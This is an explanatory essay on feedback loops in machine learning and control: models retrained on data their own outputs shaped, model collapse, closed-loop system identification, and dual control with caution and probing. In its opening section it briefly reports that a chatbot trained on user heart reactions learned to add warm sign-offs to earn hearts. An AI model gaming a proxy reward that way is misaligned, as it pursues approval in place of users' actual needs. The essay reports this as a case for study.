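# Biased learning when a deployed model trains on data its own actions shaped

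## What happens when a model learns from data it helped to make

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs affect the data its makers later train it on. For example, users of Meta's AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply they like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used those hearts to train new versions that would earn more of them. In a live test, the version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them than a version whose training ignored them.

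A deployed model takes an action, such as writing a reply, quoting a price or ranking posts, and people or sensors react. The system stores part of what happened, usually the action, the reaction and some, but never all, of the circumstances. Engineers train the next version on these records and deploy it, and its actions produce the next batch of records. One cycle can take months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours for a coding model at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor.

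There are good reasons to train a deployed model on data from its own use. Paid raters may not want what ordinary users want, and simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. But most statistical methods assume that the model's actions don't affect the source of its data, and here they do. The model learns from what engineers call closed-loop data, in which the inputs respond to the outputs during recording. In open-loop data, someone sets the inputs without regard to the outputs.

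A policy is the rule by which a model chooses its action in each situation. A chatbot's policy is how likely it is to give each possible reply. To train a policy on people's reactions, developers usually first train a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to score outputs, and then use its scores to train the policy. Meta's reward model learned from a million logged replies to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Hearts are rare, about one per thousand messages, so the engineers raised their share to a tenth of the training set. They then trained the chatbot to raise that score, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Training a model to raise a reward model's score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually relies on paid raters with written guidelines, but Meta used its users' reactions instead for one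 of the three scores.

### How the action gets into the data

An action can enter the data by three routes, and since the remedies differ it pays to keep them apart.

A model's action may depend on something that affects the outcome but is missing from the logged data. Statisticians call the resulting false association confounding. The heart reactions users gave Meta's chatbot may be an example. Han and colleagues noticed that users often left a heart to end a conversation warmly, and that a model trained too heavily to earn hearts began signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A plausible explanation is that a contented user who is about to leave tends to prompt a farewell from the chatbot and to leave a heart. The logs don't record the intention to leave, so training attributes the heart to the farewell. Alternatively, people may simply like a warm goodbye, and the logs alone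 may not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

With selection, the action determines which outcomes anyone sees. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer learns how skilled people are only if it hires them (both examples are from *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, by Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023). Pessimistic mistakes therefore last longer than optimistic ones. A lender that is too optimistic about a group makes the loans, loses money and discovers its mistake, but one that is too pessimistic makes no loans to that group and so never gets the evidence that would correct it. People can also select themselves out. If speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, some of them stop using it, and the next training set has fewer of their voices.

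Finally, the action may change the outcome itself, or the person who judges it. Pagan and colleagues describe a borrower whom a model rates as risky and who therefore pays a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The record of the default is accurate, but it reflects the borrower's risk at the high rate. A model that learns from it without taking the rate into account will treat that as the borrower's risk in general. News recommendations can also shift a reader's opinions, which then affect the reader's later clicks.

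Pagan and colleagues distinguish five kinds of loop by what a decision feeds back into: who turns up (the sampling loop), what those people are like (individual), what the system can observe about them (feature), which cases enter the training set (ML model) and how the cases turn out (outcome). This scheme classifies loops by what a decision affects rather than what prompted it, so confounding has no category of its own. They also note that a loop can reduce a bias as well as increase it. Ordinary tests do not reliably show which will happen. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline, without accounting for updates to the model.

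In the limiting case, a generative model, one that produces text or images, trains on its predecessor's outputs and its own outputs train the next model, with no feedback from the outside world. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. The model begins to lose the rare cases, and later its output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. In the simplest version the cause is sampling. If each generation trains on M examples, anything with a probability below 1/M will appear less than once on average, and when one generation misses it, no later generation can get it back. The outcome depends heavily on whether the outputs replace the real data or are added to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two for linear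 regression, with an equal batch of data in each generation. Under replacement, the test error after n generations is n times that of the first. If the data accumulate, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first, because batch i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the data and its noise enters the squared error with weight 1/i². Their small language models also got steadily worse under replacement but not under accumulation. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) stresses that accumulation can still leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress in generalisation. Some of the disagreement is about what collapse means, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in the literature. They consider it unrealistic to assume that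 developers throw the real data away, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. The most general condition so far comes from Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, who allow many models to train on one another's outputs and find that error stays under control if every model has a path, directly or through other models, to a reliable source such as natural data.

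### The thermostat

Most deployed models do get feedback from the world, but it is hard to work out what that feedback was a response to. A thermostat is a simple example.

Take a house with a heater and a thermostat that has an outdoor sensor. Let u be the heating, y the indoor temperature and v the push that the weather gives to the indoor temperature, all as departures from their averages. Then

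y = θu + v

where θ (theta) is the number an analyst would like to know: how many degrees one unit of heating adds. The thermostat's policy is

u = r − kv

Here k is how sharply the thermostat cuts the heating when the weather turns warm, and r is any variation in the heating unrelated to the weather, such as a child playing with the dial or random changes an engineer makes on purpose. Control engineers call this outside variation "excitation". The log contains u and y but not v. The analyst runs a regression, which fits the best straight line through the logged points, and takes its slope as the estimate of θ.

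With unlimited data, the slope equals the covariance of u and y divided by the variance of u. Write σr² and σv² for the variances of r and v. Because r is independent of the weather, the variance of u is σr² + k²σv² and the covariance of u with v is −kσv². The covariance of u with y is therefore θ(σr² + k²σv²) − kσv², and the slope converges to

θ − kσv²/(σr² + k²σv²)

Suppose θ, k and σv² all equal 1, so the correct estimate is 1. With no outside variation, the formula gives 0, because the thermostat cancels the weather exactly and the indoor temperature stays constant even as the heater's output changes. With σr² = 0.25 the estimate is 0.2. With σr² = 4 it is 0.8, which is closer, but the indoor temperature swings twice as widely as it would if the heater ran at a constant level regardless of the weather.

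The same problem arises without an outdoor sensor. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that responds only to the variable it controls, like an ordinary room thermostat. Over a million time steps, the correlation between the controller's output and the controlled variable was 0.002, although one directly causes the other. The correlation between the output and the outside disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance affects the controller only through the controlled variable, which hardly moves. Economists know the problem as Milton Friedman's thermostat. A blog post, *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, quotes the economist Nick Rowe's account and applies it to the US Federal Reserve: as the central bank got better at adjusting the money supply to offset other influences on prices, the correlation between money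 growth and inflation disappeared.

A bigger log would not help, because every new reading has the same link between heating and weather as the old ones. When σr² = 0.25, a hundred independent readings give a regression estimate of about 0.2, give or take 0.04. With ten thousand readings, the margin shrinks to 0.004, but the estimate stays at 0.2 and is still wrong by 0.8.

The error of 0.8 is bias, so more data will not remove it. The analyst can still recover θ if the thermostat also logs r, the random part of its own behaviour. They estimate how much the temperature changes with r and how much the heating changes with r, then divide the first by the second. The weather drops out because it is unrelated to r, and the ratio converges to 1. (Statisticians call r an instrumental variable. Logging the weather and including it in the regression would also work here.) The remaining error is noise,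 which shrinks with more data. In a typical run it is about 0.2 after a hundred readings and about 0.02 after ten thousand.

Without r, no method can recover θ from the log, however large it grows. A second house could have a heater twice as strong, a thermostat that responds half as sharply and weather that swings twice as widely. Its indoor temperature would also be perfectly flat, and its heating would vary exactly as much as in the first house. The two logs would match in every statistical respect, even though θ is 1 in the first house and 2 in the second. θ is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely. But an analyst who also knows k from the thermostat's design can work out v from u, subtract it from y and get θ, so knowledge of the policy can sometimes stand in for outside variation.

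Suppose engineers now update the thermostat, which has been fixed so far, after each batch of data. They estimate θ by plain regression on that batch alone, then set k to 1 divided by the estimate, which would cancel the weather if the estimate were right. Keeping σr² at 0.25, they start from k = 1, the correct value. The first estimate is 0.2, which makes the heater seem weaker than it is, so they raise k to 5. The thermostat now overreacts severely, and because the heating varies much more, the next estimate is 0.80. The following two are 0.31 and 0.70. The swings shrink until the estimate settles near 0.52, with k near 1.9, and further retraining changes neither. On a day when the weather alone would have made the house one degree too warm, this thermostat leaves it about 0.9 of a degree too cold.

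## Identifying an industrial process while its controller is running

Engineers who want a better controller for a factory face the thermostat problem on a larger scale. They first need a model of how the process responds to its inputs. Building this model is called system identification, and most of the data available for it was recorded while the old controller was running.

Engineers can seldom switch the controller off. Without it, an unstable process would go out of control, and a stable one might make spoiled goods or become dangerous. In an economy or a living body, nobody can remove the feedback. According to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), the most common reason is that factories, heating systems and waterworks log their signals around the clock in normal operation, and switching off the controller for an experiment would cost too much.

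For years engineers were unsure whether records made while a controller was running could yield a correct model. Some held that even where theory allowed it, the accuracy would be poor. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström surveyed the dispute in a 1976 conference paper, *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, and their 1977 journal version reached a wider audience. They attributed the confusion to the failure of several common methods on closed-loop data. Other methods give correct answers from the same records, under conditions that can be stated exactly.

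### When the estimate describes the controller

Write the process and its controller as

y = Gu + He

u = r − Fy

The measured output is y, such as the thickness of the paper leaving a machine, and the input is u, such as a valve setting. G is the process the engineer wants to estimate. The random shocks e are unpredictable from the past, and H spreads each shock over time, so v = He is the whole disturbance. F is the controller's policy, and r is outside variation, such as a change of target or a test signal. Unlike the thermostat, which had a sensor for the weather, this controller reacts only to the output.

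G, H and F act on past values as well as present ones, so they are not single numbers. At any one frequency, though, each of them only rescales and shifts a sine wave, which amounts to multiplying it by a complex number, and ordinary algebra works. Solving the two equations gives

u = S(r − Fv)

y = S(Gr + v)

where S = 1/(1 + GF) measures how far the feedback shrinks a disturbance. The disturbance v reaches both the input and the output, and this is where the trouble starts.

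Spectral analysis, one of the methods that fail, amounts to computing the thermostat's regression slope separately at each frequency. It divides Φyu, which measures how y and u vary together, by Φu, the power of u. Write Φr and Φv for the power of r and v, and F* for the complex conjugate of F. Because r and v are independent, their cross terms average out, which leaves

Φyu = |S|²(GΦr − F*Φv)

Φu = |S|²(Φr + |F|²Φv)

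The factor |S|² cancels, and with unlimited data the estimate of G converges to

(GΦr − F*Φv)/(Φr + |F|²Φv)

Without outside variation, Φr is zero, and since |F|² = FF*, the whole expression reduces to −1/F. The engineer's estimate of the process is then the negative inverse of the controller. When r is zero, the controller enforces y = −u/F exactly at every moment, whereas y = Gu holds only up to a disturbance, so a method that fits the tightest relation between the two signals will recover the controller's.

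Take a frequency at which G, F and Φv all equal 1. The estimate is −1 with no outside variation, 0 when Φr is 1, 0.6 when it is 4 and 0.98 when it is 99. (In a set of Linköping lecture slides, Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, prints a minus sign in the denominator. It must be a misprint, because the denominator stands for the input's power, which the same slides give as a sum, and with a minus sign it would be negative here whenever Φr is below 1.)

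Gustavsson and colleagues credit several people with noticing this problem, among them the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. He pointed out that spectral analysis requires the disturbance to be independent of the input, which feedback rules out. He proposed requiring a causal model, in which the output depends only on earlier inputs. George Box and John MacGregor showed that methods based on correlations fail for the same reason. They also proposed a test for whether a record contains feedback, and worked with data on polymer viscosity and from a paper machine.

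### Models that fit equally well

Insisting on causality is not always enough. Gustavsson and colleagues showed this with about the simplest process there is:

y(t) + a·y(t−1) = b·u(t−1) + e(t)

The controller is u(t) = g·y(t), with no outside variation. Substituting it into the process gives

y(t) = (bg − a)·y(t−1) + e(t)

The engineer wants both a and b, but the log determines only bg − a. For any number γ, replacing a with a + γg and b with b + γ leaves bg − a unchanged, so the new pair fits the log exactly as well as the true one.

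Suppose a = −0.9, b = 0.5 and g = −0.8. Then bg − a is 0.5, so half of each deviation carries over to the next step. Choosing γ = −1 gives a model with a = −0.1 and b = −0.5. In this model, raising the input lowers the output, when in the real process it raises the output. Yet the model's predictions match those of the true model at every step, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 is also 0.5.

The mistake would show up only when someone acted on it. An engineer who trusted the wrong model would set g to 0.2 to remove all carry-over. On the real process, that setting gives y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t), so every shock stays in the output permanently and the output wanders without limit.

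Knowing k solved the analyst's problem in the thermostat example, but knowing g doesn't help here because the analyst can already calculate it from the log by dividing u by y. If the analyst knew a, they could calculate b from the one number in the log.

So would a second controller. Run the process for a while with g = −0.4, and the carry-over rises to 0.7. The wrong model predicts 0.3. The two measured values give two equations,

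−0.8b − a = 0.5

−0.4b − a = 0.7

and subtracting one from the other gives b = 0.5, hence a = −0.9. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, works through the same example and shows that the solution is unique whenever the two gains differ. How much they differ matters in practice, though. With a thousand readings under each controller, the estimate of b above has a standard error of about 0.09. If the second gain had been −0.7 instead of −0.4, the standard error would be about 0.38, which is hardly better than not knowing.

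### What makes a process identifiable

The safest way to make a process identifiable is to vary its inputs from outside the feedback loop. Gustavsson and colleagues proved that if each input gets its own independent test signal, the process is identifiable whatever the feedback does. The signals must also be rich enough, which engineers measure by their order of persistent excitation. A signal is persistently exciting of order m if no weighted sum of m successive values is always zero. A constant has order 1, a sine wave has order 2, and white noise, which is independent from one moment to the next, has every order.

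In *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) work out how rich a test signal needs to be. ARMAX is a standard family of linear models that includes the example above. From the delay and the complexity of the process and the controller, they calculate a number γ, unrelated to the γ above. If it is negative, the process is identifiable with no outside variation. Otherwise, a test signal of any order above γ is enough. In the example γ is 1, so a single sine wave is sufficient. Their proof avoids a technical assumption that an earlier proof needed. They also give a method for choosing the test signal step by step so that it disturbs the output only within limits the user sets.

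If the plant can't tolerate a test signal, engineers can switch between controllers instead. They need at least 1 + (number of inputs)/(number of outputs) controllers, or two for a process with one input and one output and four for a process with three inputs and one output. The controllers must differ in the right way. Gustavsson and colleagues thought switching might often be more practical, since it can be easier to find several controllers that each do an acceptable job than one good enough to leave room for a test signal.

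The last possibility is prior knowledge of the structure. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, found the exact conditions for a fixed, noise-free controller with no outside variation. Roughly, either the process must have enough delay or the controller must be complicated enough relative to the process. One extra step of delay does it in the example. If the input takes two steps to act, the logged output follows

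y(t) = −a·y(t−1) + bg·y(t−2) + e(t)

and the log now pins down two numbers. With the same values as before these are 0.9 and −0.4, and dividing −0.4 by the known gain of −0.8 gives b = 0.5. The delay separates what the process does by itself from what the controller does to it.

This only works if the engineer is right about the delay. Suppose the input acts after one step, as in the original process, but the engineer believes it takes two. The log follows y(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) + e(t). The two-step model fits it perfectly with a = −0.5 and b = 0, so the engineer concludes that the valve has no effect.

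Later checks on the same log would not reveal the error. The forecast errors look random, as they should, and the model does equally well on fresh data from the same loop. Gustavsson and colleagues, who credit the point to Torsten Bohlin, explain why. The controller keeps u(t) − g·y(t) at zero, so one can add any multiple of this expression, at any delay, to the process equation and get a different model that still fits the data. Ruling out the wrong models requires other information, such as the physics of the plant or an experiment under different conditions.

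### Three ways to use the same data

The direct method ignores the feedback and treats the logged u and y as if they came from an open-loop experiment. It looks for the G and H that best forecast each output from earlier inputs and outputs. This can work where spectral analysis failed because the earlier inputs and outputs are already fixed when the shock e(t) arrives, and the shock is independent of them however the inputs were chosen. The true model's forecasts have error exactly e(t), and no forecast from past data can do better. So if the process is identifiable, the best-fitting model is the true one. The argument requires a delay somewhere in the loop, which the thermostat lacked because its heating responded to the weather instantly.

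The indirect method relies on outside variation. Because r is independent of the disturbance, estimating how y responds to r is an open-loop problem, and any standard method can do it. Call that response T. In the loop T = G/(1 + GF), so an engineer who knows F can solve for the process:

G = T/(1 − FT)

The engineer must have logged r and must know the controller exactly. Real controllers tend to behave in undocumented ways. For example, a fully open valve can't open further. Enqvist warns that any such departure from the assumed F makes the estimate of G less accurate. According to *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025), parameters that are identifiable in open loop may not be identifiable in closed loop, depending on what the engineer knows about the controller.

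The joint input-output method treats u and y as responses to r. It estimates those responses, S and GS respectively, and divides GS by S to get G. The same ratio recovered θ from the thermostat's log once the log included r. The method doesn't require knowledge of the controller. A two-stage variant reconstructs the part of u that r caused, then regresses y on that part alone. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) similarly uses a known injected signal as an instrumental variable, for both stable and unstable processes, and the engineer doesn't have to know what the controller itself contributed to the input.

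Dividing by an estimate of S is risky where control is good, because S is small there and noise can push the estimate close to zero. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, note that such frequency-by-frequency ratios may therefore have infinite variance in any finite sample, and that the risk is greatest at low frequencies.

The three methods are more closely related than they seem. Forssell and Ljung (1999), in *Closed-loop identification revisited*, showed that most of them are the same forecasting method with the process and noise models written in different ways. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, found that the direct method and several modern indirect ones reach the same accuracy in the limit of very large models and much larger data sets. Outside that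 limit, Enqvist rates the indirect and joint methods as typically noisier, and the thesis *Properties and Usage of Closed-loop Identification Methods* also concludes that they are no more accurate than the direct method.

Unlike the direct method, they can give the correct G for a linear process even if the engineer's noise model, H, is badly wrong.

*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), which uses neural networks as the model, finds that for nonlinear processes the indirect route makes the bias much smaller, reducing it to a second-order effect, but does not remove it. The estimate converges to the truth regardless of what the noise looks like only when the process is linear.

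### What a wrong noise model costs

Suppose a process has no memory of its own but its disturbance does:

y(t) = b·u(t−1) + e(t) + c·e(t−1)

The controller is u(t) = r(t) − f·y(t). An engineer using the direct method wrongly assumes that the disturbance has no memory (H = 1) and regresses y(t) on u(t−1).

Follow the shock e(t−1). It moved the previous output, the controller responded, and so u(t−1) contains −f·e(t−1). The same shock is still present in the current output as c·e(t−1). Input and disturbance therefore have a covariance of −fcλ, where λ is the variance of e, and the estimate converges to

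b − fcλ/σu²

where σu² is the variance of the input. Let b and c be 0.5, let f and λ be 1, and give r a variance of 0.75. The input variance then works out at 2 and the estimate at 0.25, half the true value. Raising the variance of r to 3 brings the estimate up to 0.4. If the engineer instead lets the model include c, the forecast accounts for the leftover shock, and the estimate converges to 0.5 in both cases. In open loop f would be zero and the wrong noise model would do no harm to b, which is probably why engineers used to open-loop work were careless about it.

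The general formula, as Enqvist gives it, holds at each frequency. If B is the bias in the estimate of G, then

|B|² = (λ/Φu) · (Φuᵉ/Φu) · |H₀ − H|²

Here H₀ is the true noise model, H is the one the engineer used, and Φuᵉ is the part of the input's power that comes from the noise through the controller. The bias disappears if the noise model is right or the noise never reaches the input, and it shrinks as the input becomes stronger relative to the noise. *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) studies the same error and shows how to set up the noise model to avoid it.

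A Linköping University exercise demonstrates this with 10,000 samples from a feedback loop whose true process students can look up. A model with the correct structure for the process but no noise model differs greatly from the true process. Adding a suitable noise model brings it very close. Spectral analysis produces a false peak near one radian per second, caused by the noise and the feedback, and the software draws a narrow confidence band around it. Confidence bands reflect noise but not bias, so a student who didn't know the true process would have no reason to doubt the peak.

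### Feedback can make for a better experiment

All this makes feedback sound like a handicap to work around, and in one respect it is. Gevers and colleagues give the variance of the estimated process, for large models, as roughly

(n/N) · Φv/Φuʳ

where n is the order of the model, N is the number of readings and Φuʳ is the part of the input's power that comes from r. Movements of the input that merely answer the noise don't count. If a fifth of the input's power comes from outside variation, the engineer needs five times as much data as in an open-loop experiment with the same total input power.

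That comparison holds the input fixed, but in a real plant the limit is more often on the output. A paper mill, for example, can let thickness vary only so much before customers return the paper. Gustavsson and colleagues argued that the fair comparison is between experiments that disturb the output equally, and that experiments with feedback can then perform better.

The earlier process with a = −0.9 and b = 0.5 shows why. Suppose the shocks have a variance of 1 and the plant can tolerate an output variance of 2. With the controller off, the output variance is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, even without a test signal, which rules out an open-loop experiment. With g = −1.8, the controller cancels all carry-over and the variance falls to 1. The plant can then tolerate a white-noise test signal with a variance of up to 4, which adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the output variance and brings it to the limit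 of 2.

For first-order processes of this type, Gustavsson and colleagues proved that the combined precision of the estimates is greatest when feedback makes the output as steady as possible and a test signal uses the whole remaining allowance. Switching between two controllers, each for half the time, does equally well (in the example their gains would be about −0.39 and −3.21). No open-loop input can match either design, except in a degenerate case. Gustavsson and colleagues thought the result plausible for more complicated processes but did not prove it. The abstract of *Direct and two-step methods for closed-loop identification* similarly reports that closed-loop experiments can generally give the smaller variance when output power is limited. In the first-order example that Gustavsson and colleagues tried with a limit on the input instead, an open-loop experiment did just as well.

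Further data came from the *Sea Swift*, a supertanker of 255,000 tons deadweight. The goal was to model how its heading responds to the rudder, which an autopilot designer needs to know. The data came from two experiments in the Indian Ocean in similar weather, with readings every ten seconds. One ran for 78 minutes in open loop. The other ran for 59 minutes with a simple controller steering and extra rudder movements added to make sure the ship's steering dynamics could be identified. The rudder signal had about four times as much variance in the closed-loop run as in the open-loop run, but the heading varied only a quarter as much.

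The two runs produced models of the same order with broadly similar coefficients. One coefficient for the ship's own motion, for example, was −0.297 ± 0.037 in open loop and −0.330 ± 0.034 in closed loop. The largest gap was in a rudder coefficient, which was −1.38 ± 0.23 in open loop and −2.15 ± 0.25 in closed loop, a difference that the stated errors do not easily explain. Both models contained a slow unstable mode, which the researchers had expected because they knew such a ship could be unstable under some loads. Gustavsson and colleagues judged the two experiments comparable in results and accuracy. But with the controller on, the ship stayed close enough to its course that the crew could have run the experiment for longer.

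According to the theory, the best experiment uses the controller that keeps the output steadiest, but designing that controller requires the model the experiment is meant to produce. Gustavsson and colleagues could offer only a rule of thumb, which is to start with the best controller available, perhaps a self-tuning one, and add a test signal.

Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, proposed a more systematic method. They measured success by the resulting controller's performance, which may differ from the model's accuracy. An engineer spends part of the available time on an open-loop experiment, designs a provisional controller from it, and collects the rest of the data with that controller running. Given enough data, the final controller performs better than one designed from open-loop data alone.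 The proof requires that the controller depend smoothly on both the process and the noise model, which excludes some popular design methods. It also assumes that the true process is among the engineer's candidate models, so that noise is the only source of error. Even then the scheme is not optimal, and the thesis *Closed-loop Identification* argues more generally that repeating the experiment with the current controller is not the best use of the data.

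## Caution and probing when the effect of an action is unknown

In the experiments described so far, engineers decided how much to disturb a process, collected the data and then designed a controller. A controller that learns while it operates has no separate experiment. Each action has to keep the process near its target and also produces the next piece of data, but the action that best controls the process is rarely the one that produces the most informative data.

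Alexander Feldbaum, a control theorist in Moscow, named this problem dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). By *Dual control theory. IV* (1961), he had a general procedure for finding the optimal strategy. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described a controller that combines trial actions, taken to gain knowledge, with directive actions that bring the process to the required state. Engineers now call the trial actions probing, and machine learning researchers call them exploration.

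### One action, two jobs

A very small system shows the conflict:

y(t+1) = y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t)

A controller uses a pump to keep the water in a tank at a target level. The distance of the water level from its target is y, the pump setting is u, and e is a random gain or loss of water with variance σ². Without pumping, the random changes accumulate, and engineers call such a process an integrator. One unit of pumping raises the level by an unknown amount b. The controller has only an estimate b̂ and a variance P that measures the estimate's uncertainty.

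Even the sign of b may be unknown, for instance if the pump might be wired backwards. Then no fixed rule of the form u = −ky works for both signs. The rule multiplies each deviation by 1 − bk, which shrinks it only if bk is between 0 and 2, and no single k achieves that for both b = 0.5 and b = −0.5. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (1987) uses this integrator as his standard example of a process that a learning controller can handle but ordinary feedback can't.

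If b were known, the best action would be −y/b, which cancels the deviation and leaves only the noise. Certainty equivalence means acting as if the estimate were exactly true:

u = −y/b̂

A cautious controller allows for the uncertainty. Averaged over the possible values of b and e, the squared deviation at the next step is

(y + b̂u)² + u²P + σ²

The middle term grows with the square of the action, because an error in b matters more when the pump runs harder. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the cautious action:

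u = −b̂y/(b̂² + P)

Let y, σ² and P equal 1 and let b̂ be 0.5. The certainty-equivalent action is then −2 and the cautious action is −0.4. The estimate is so uncertain that there is a 31% chance that b is negative, in which case pumping moves the level the wrong way. The expected squared deviation is 5 after the certainty-equivalent action, 1.8 after the cautious one and 2 if the pump stays off, so certainty equivalence is much worse here than doing nothing.

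It teaches far more, though. The change in the level is bu + e, and dividing it by u gives a measurement of b whose error has variance σ²/u². When two independent pieces of evidence are combined, the reciprocals of their variances add, so the new variance is

Pσ²/(σ² + u²P)

This comes to 0.2 after the certainty-equivalent action and 0.86 after the cautious one. The formula doesn't contain the outcome, so the controller can calculate how much it will learn from an action before taking it, but neither rule uses this information. A certainty-equivalent controller learns quickly here only by accident, and in other problems it can settle permanently on a wrong estimate.

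### How a cautious controller turns itself off

Caution does little harm if b is constant. But if b drifts, as it would in a pump that wears, a cautious controller can stop acting altogether, which engineers call the turn-off phenomenon.

Suppose the drift adds 0.05 to the variance of b between steps. Let the estimate be 0.1 and its variance 0.1, keep σ² at 1, and for simplicity hold y at 1 and b̂ at 0.1 throughout. The first cautious action is −0.91. It removes about 8% of the variance, which falls to 0.092, and the drift then raises it to 0.142. Because the variance is now higher, the next action is only −0.66 and removes 6%. The third action is −0.52. By the tenth step the variance is 0.47, and the action is only −0.21 and removes 2% of the variance.

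This doesn't correct itself because cautious actions remove too little variance. An action lowers the variance by u²P²/(σ² + u²P), which is less than u²P²/σ². A cautious action is always smaller in size than b̂y/P, so it lowers the variance by less than b̂²y²/σ². In the example, that limit is 0.01, while the drift adds 0.05.

In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2026) notes that turn-off usually happens when b or the control signal is small, and considers cautious control unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. In the tank, the neglected level eventually drifts so far from its target that even a cautious controller has to act firmly, and then it learns again. A process that tends to return to its target by itself does not force the controller to act this way, so it could go without effective control for much longer.

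### The equation for the best compromise

To find the best action, the controller has to count what it will know later as part of its situation now. Let V(t; y, b̂, P) be the lowest expected sum of squared deviations from the next step to the end of the task. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(t; y, b̂, P) = min over u of E[ y′² + V(t+1; y′, b̂′, P′) ]

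The primes mark values one step later. The new level is y′ = y + bu + e, the new variance P′ is the one given above, and the new estimate is

b̂′ = b̂ + K(y′ − y − b̂u), where K = uP/(σ² + u²P)

The expression in brackets is the part of the movement that the old estimate didn't predict. The action u appears in all three updates, so solving the equation balances steering against learning without an extra term to reward exploration.

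One solves it backwards, starting from the last step. There the cautious action is optimal, because there is no later cost that learning could reduce. With two steps left, it is no longer optimal, because what one learns from the first action can improve the second. The table continues the example with b̂ = 0.5 and y = σ² = P = 1, assuming that b is constant and the second action is cautious.

| First action | Expected squared deviation, next step | Variance of b afterwards | Expected squared deviation, step after | Total |
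|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 4.60 |
| −0.4 (cautious) | 1.80 | 0.86 | 2.58 | 4.38 |
| −0.7 | 1.91 | 0.67 | 2.37 | 4.28 |
| −2 (certainty-equivalent) | 5.00 | 0.20 | 1.97 | 6.97 |

The best first action is close to −0.7. Compared with the cautious action, it raises the expected cost of the next step by 0.11 and lowers that of the step after by 0.21, entirely because the controller has a better estimate of b by then. Pushing harder than the cautious action to improve this estimate is called probing. With more steps left, the controller could use the estimate more often, so probing would usually be worth more.

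The figures for the second step already require numerical integration, and each earlier step adds another minimisation and another average over a function that has no formula. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies an even simpler system, in which the output has no memory, and notes that the equation still generally has no closed-form solution. The usual numerical method is to store V on a grid, but the grid soon becomes impossibly large. With ten unknown parameters, the beliefs consist of ten estimates and 55 variances and covariances, so a grid with ten points for each would have 10⁶⁵ points. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Wittenmark, 1995) describes the optimal solution as quite easy to characterise but numerically demanding to find.

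The tank is one of the few cases solved numerically. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed its optimal control law. Rescaling reduces the three variables to two: y/σ, the deviation in units of noise, and b̂/√P, the number of standard deviations between the estimate and zero. The second measures how sure the controller can be of the sign of b. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, reports that a 128 by 128 grid is then enough and shows solutions for 3 and 30 steps.

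When the estimate is accurate, the optimal action agrees with both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent one. When the deviation is large, the optimal action stays close to the cautious one, presumably because correcting a large deviation already provides a lot of information. When the estimate is poor and the deviation moderate, the optimal controller acts more strongly than either simple rule. A slight change in the situation can also switch the optimal action from a small cautious correction to a large probe. This happens when the expected loss has two separate low points, one for each kind of action, and the change reverses which is lower.

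Åström also ran the optimal law on an integrator whose b varied tenfold in size and changed sign halfway through. The controller had little difficulty. It began to probe well before the sign change and alternated between caution and probing as b passed through zero, where a cautious controller would have turned itself off.

### Cheaper substitutes

Exact solutions cannot be found for most processes, so engineers use approximations. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, notes that many of these start from the cautious controller and add some form of probing.

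The simplest addition is a random perturbation, such as a signal that switches unpredictably between +1 and −1. It provides the outside variation that makes a process identifiable, whatever the controller's current estimates are. But it increases the expected squared deviation by the same amount whether or not there is anything left to learn. If b is already known to be 0.5, for example, a perturbation of ±1 still adds 0.25 at every step.

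A lower limit on the action's size avoids most of that waste. The controller takes the cautious action unless it is smaller than the limit, in which case it takes an action of the limit's size in the same direction. In the drifting example, with a limit of 1, the variance would settle at 0.25 instead of growing. Ritschel points out that the limit doesn't prevent turn-off and only adds a disturbance when turn-off happens. A related design caps the uncertainty. To keep the new variance from exceeding M, u² must be at least σ²(1/M − 1/P). This requirement disappears once P is below M.

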